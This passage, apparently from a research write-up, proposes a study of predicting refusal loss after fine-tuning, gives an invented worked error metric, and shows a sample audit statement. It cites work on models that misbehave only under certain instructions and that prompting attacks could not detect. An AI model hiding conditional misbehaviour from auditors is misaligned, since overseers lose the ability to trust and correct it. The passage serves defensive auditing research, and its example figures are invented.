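5. Predict it again with the extrapolated models included, keeping the total number of generated answers the same.
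6. Compare the average errors, and report them separately for the harmless controls.

Cao and colleagues' recipe would be a good start, since it produced both fine-tunes that lost refusal and ones that kept it. Holding out whole model families is important because a formula can fit the quirks of one family. The 18 models in the RAS test were not used to calibrate the score, but they came from the same three families as the models that were.

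As a control, the study should compare a model with itself, as *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* recommends, since a sound method should find no difference. It should also test fine-tunes that kept their refusals, to measure how often extrapolation falsely indicates a loss, and include losses that ordinary tests miss. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* paired five models that misbehave only under certain instructions with five that never do, and ten prompting attacks could not distinguish the two models in each pair. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the success of an audit varies greatly with how the model was trained, so the study should include models trained by more than one method.

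For model i, let y_i be the true value, e_i the prediction from the two checkpoints, and x_i the prediction that includes extrapolation. The average gain from extrapolating is:

G = (1/n) Σ (|y_i − e_i| − |y_i − x_i|)

In this invented example, the target is the further loss of refusal, in percentage points, after the developer doubles the training.

| Model | True further loss | Prediction from checkpoints | Prediction with extrapolation |
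|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless control | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Moderate loss | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| Severe loss | 30 | 18 | 27 |

The average error falls from 5.7 to 3.7 points, so G is 2.0. But the error for the harmless control more than doubles, which could matter more than the lower average to an auditor who mostly examines harmless models. To calculate an interval for G, the researchers should resample whole families, because fine-tunes of related models are not independent. With only three or four families held out, the interval would be wide.

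### A model audit statement

Until someone runs such a study, an audit report should keep the measured loss separate from any estimate based on extrapolation. This example is for an invented customer-service model.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Models | The auditor compared the fine-tuned model with the safety-trained checkpoint from which its training started. The developer's training log and a test of the weights both support this. |
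| Estimate | On 500 harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from 98% to 60%, a loss of 38 percentage points. |
| Interval | The 95% interval is 33.6 to 42.4 points, based on paired answers to the same requests. It does not cover judging errors or differences between fine-tuning runs. |
| Harmless requests | The refusal rate on 250 harmless requests fell from 4% to 2%. |
| Tests passed | The models rebuilt at α = 0 and α = 1 matched the originals. Answers stayed coherent up to α = 1.5. The auditor read 100 answers and agreed with the judge on 97. |
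| Extrapolation | At α = 1.5 the refusal rate was 24%, with a 95% interval of 20% to 28%. Five random changes of the same size, starting from the fine-tuned model, left it between 57% and 61%. The direction of the fine-tuning change therefore matters, but this does not alter the estimate. |
| Activations | A probe trained on the reference model still separated harmful from harmless requests at the end of the request. Just before the answer, 41% of the original separation remained. |
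| Claims not made | The auditor does not claim that the loss would be the same for other requests, languages or jailbreaks, or after another fine-tuning run on the same data. The results do not predict the effect of further training, measure the model's dangerous capabilities, or show what share of its safety training fine-tuning reversed. |
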